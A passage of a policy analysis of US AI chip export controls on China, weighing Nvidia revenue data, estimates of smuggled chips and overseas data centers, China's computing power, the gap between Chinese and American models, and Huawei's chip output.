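Nvidia's revenue figures are weak evidence of how well the controls worked, because they leave out much of the computing power that Chinese companies use. Other estimates suggest that the controls limited China's computing power, although smuggled chips and data centers abroad offset much of the effect. The best Chinese models probably trail American ones by six to eighteen months, a small gap given how much less computing power China has.

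### What Nvidia counts as revenue from China

In Q3 FY2026 Nvidia began assigning revenue to the country where the direct customer has its headquarters, and it recalculated earlier years to match. The table compares the recalculated figures with those Nvidia first published, which used the customer's billing location. Both sets include Hong Kong and cover all products, including gaming cards, not just data center sales.

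| Fiscal year | China revenue, headquarters basis | Share of total revenue | China revenue as first published | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| FY2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% | $17.1 billion | 13% |
| FY2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% | – | – |

FY2025 was the first full fiscal year under the October 2023 rules. China's share of revenue fell noticeably that year on the old basis, but on the new basis it barely changed and dollar sales doubled.

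Singapore probably explains much of the difference. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, which compiles the older figures, lists $23.7 billion from Singapore in FY2025. When revenue is assigned by customer headquarters instead, all countries outside the United States, Taiwan and China account for only $4.4 billion combined. At least $19.3 billion of the sales billed to Singapore must therefore have gone to customers headquartered in those three places, probably including Chinese companies that bought through Singapore. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) called the old basis "shipping destination", but Nvidia's earlier annual report refers to billing location.

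Neither the old method nor the new one shows where the chips are. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping destination may be in a different place from the headquarters of the company that buys the chips. A sale to Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Hong Kong, counts as Chinese even if Lenovo puts the chips into servers for a German company, and a sale to an American manufacturer counts as American even if its servers end up in Shenzhen.

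Sales of the H20 better indicate how much of the revenue came from AI chips used in China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, puts China's H20 imports at almost $18 billion between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US restriction in April 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of that in the last quarter of this period, after FY2025 had ended, which leaves about $13 billion for FY2025. That is roughly 12% of the year's data center revenue, in line with Huang's remark that China's share had halved. The other $12 billion of China revenue came from other products, and perhaps from chips that Chinese-owned companies used or resold abroad.

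In FY2026, H20 sales to China fell by nearly two-thirds to about $4.7 billion. The H20 was Nvidia's main AI chip for China, but the company's total China revenue fell by only a fifth. Nvidia said that roughly $60 million of the H20 sales came under the August 2025 licenses and that it had not yet earned anything from licensed H200s. The other $15 billion or so of China revenue probably included some data center equipment, such as networking gear or chips in servers that Chinese-owned manufacturers sold elsewhere, since Nvidia's revenue from everything outside data centers was only $22.2 billion worldwide.

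### Smuggled chips

Nvidia's accounts record smuggled chips as sales to a country other than China. Researchers compare them with legal sales by converting both into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic speed. An H20 counts as about 0.15 H100-equivalents.

Extrapolating from known cases, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made an early estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

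Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026: 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers combined two calculations:

- One starts from indictments and press reports, which allege the diversion of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers discounted these for false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then scaled them up for cases that nobody had found. This gave a median of 530,000.
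- The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gave a median of 700,000.

The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend heavily on guesswork. For the first, the researchers assumed that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, the true total is four times the known one, but at 80%, the top of the range they considered, it is 1.25 times. The second calculation relies partly on the CNAS model, so it is not a fully independent check on the earlier estimate.

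Two alleged cases account for nearly 90% of the known total. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China, though other passages suggest at least half of the $2.5 billion worth got there. The second case rests on Bloomberg's reporting about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider whose chips may not have gone to China at all. A plea deal in a much smaller prosecution covers about 1,800 H100s believed to have reached China.

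Customs records offer separate evidence of how well the controls worked. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a December analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the value visible in trade statistics at no less than about $11 billion in 2026 alone. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is enough power for roughly a million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of the server and network. However, the trade category includes ordinary servers, and countries often disagree about where a shipment came from, so these figures indicate only the rough scale.

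The H20s China imported legally came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips. Smuggling may therefore have brought China more arithmetic capacity than the $18 billion H20 business did. Smuggled chips compare less favorably for running models, where the H20's fast memory matters.

### Data centers abroad

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centers, which was generally legal until a November 2026 rule. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this capacity would grow from about a million H100-equivalents at the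 end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

These rough estimates don't separate rented capacity from data centers that Chinese companies own abroad. Chinese companies probably used restricted chips abroad mainly by renting them, because the 2023 rule required a license for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere. When a Malaysian operator bought the chips and rented them to ByteDance, Nvidia's China revenue did not change.

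According to Kok and colleagues, the November rule on remote access quickly led at least two of Nvidia's server partners to suspend deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, and bankers to pause work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance. If the government enforces the rule, the 2.8 million projection is now far too high.

### Did China end up with less computing power?

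Supporters say that the controls cut both the quality and the quantity of chips China could buy. The quality of legal chips clearly fell, since the H20 was far weaker than the H800. But Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 came from Nvidia's much newer Blackwell generation, which weakens the supporters' point about quality.

China's total AI computing power is harder to measure, but every estimate puts it far behind that of the United States. Epoch AI calculated in October 2026 that about 10% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 had gone to China, including chips made there, and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the world total of 20 million, but it includes capacity that Chinese companies use abroad.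 An earlier study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave China 15% and the United States about 75%. It measured only the performance of known AI supercomputers, so the lower estimates since then are not evidence that China's share fell.

Chinese chipmakers have not replaced the Nvidia supply that the controls cut off. Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Those chips will have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

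| Computing power available to Chinese companies or kept from them | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| H20s imported legally | 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Through 2025 |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Data centers abroad | About 1 million | End of 2026, projected |
| H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | November 2026 |

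The periods differ, so the rows should not be added up.

China would probably have had less computing power than the United States even without export controls, because American companies have much more money to spend on chips. This is partly because they earn more from AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from it as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

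Chinese buyers wanted more chips than they could get legally. They paid smugglers up to about twice the manufacturer's price and moved some of their work to data centers abroad. This suggests that the controls made computing power scarcer and more expensive, even though restricted chips still reached China.

By late 2026, Chinese policy was contributing to the shortage too. The 600,000 H200s that Beijing had reportedly kept out of the mainland would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's production for the year. The United States had approved sales of these chips, so their absence was not an effect of the October 2023 rules.

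### How far behind are Chinese models?

Liang Wenfeng, founder of the leading Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that China trails the United States in AI by six to eighteen months. Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that he blamed limited computing power rather than a lack of talent. The remarks come from a leaked transcript that Bloomberg had not verified (Fortune, 2026). A founder seeking money for chips also has a reason to blame a shortage of computing power, and Liang had just raised $7 billion.

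Other evidence supports at least the claim of a shortage. In November 2026, DeepSeek cut off long conversations and capped daily use for non-paying users to save computing power, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). After the new US rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to advanced chips could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he told investors. Alibaba's chief executive said his company might scale back its long-term data center expansion.

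Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months, which is within Liang's range. If these estimates are about right, Chinese developers have stayed fairly close with a small fraction of the computing power. One way to do this is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a company benefit from computing power that a competitor has already used. Ahmed listed a crackdown on distillation among the pressures facing Chinese labs.

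The small gap is evidence against the claim that the controls secured a large American lead, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. Chinese models might have matched American ones if Chinese developers had been able to buy H100s freely. The delay could also matter a lot because models are improving quickly. But none of these estimates shows how the gap has changed since October 2023, so they can't show whether the government met its aim of preserving or extending the lead.

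### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the United States gave up a large market and encouraged China to build its own chips. Nvidia is the most prominent of them, and it would earn more if the government let it sell more. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was long one of the most vocal advocates in Washington for chip sales to China.

Huawei's growth is the best evidence for this view. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei made 200,000 AI chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million to China. Huawei's output rose to an estimated 800,000 in 2025 and should nearly double in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion, based on orders from customers including Alibaba,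 ByteDance and Tencent.

Chinese developers are also adapting their work to domestic chips, which could make it harder for Nvidia to win them back. Liang told investors that training on more of these chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Experts cited in *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle (2026), said tighter restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

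The controls probably strengthened demand for Chinese chips, but supply is limited. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, projected that even under aggressive assumptions Huawei would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 is similar. Huawei can keep growing quickly and still fall further behind, because Nvidia is increasing both the number and the power of its chips.

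Much of Huawei's recent growth also relied on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled such parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. If it can use only Chinese-made memory of this kind, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

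This weakens the critics' argument, but it is mainly evidence for the controls on chipmaking equipment, which keep Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from matching TSMC's most advanced processes. Those controls could remain in place even if Nvidia were free to sell finished chips, so a critic could support them and still argue that banning chip sales gave Huawei customers for no good reason. The main drawback of that position is that China would get more computing power immediately, while its domestic supply is still small.

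Nvidia has lost the Chinese market but has grown rapidly without it. In May 2026, it reported record quarterly data center revenue of $75.2 billion, up 92% from a year earlier, and assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers in its forecast. Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for all of 2026 is about what Nvidia's data center business was taking in every ten days by the autumn.

It is also unclear how much of the Chinese market Nvidia could regain if the United States lifted the controls. China was pursuing self-reliance in chips before October 2023, and it restricted imports of both the H20 and the H200 after the United States had allowed their sale. Critics of the controls can argue that repeated US restrictions made China less willing to depend on Nvidia, which is plausible given the abrupt H20 cutoff in April 2025. But by 2026, a change in US policy alone could no longer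 restore Nvidia's old position in China.
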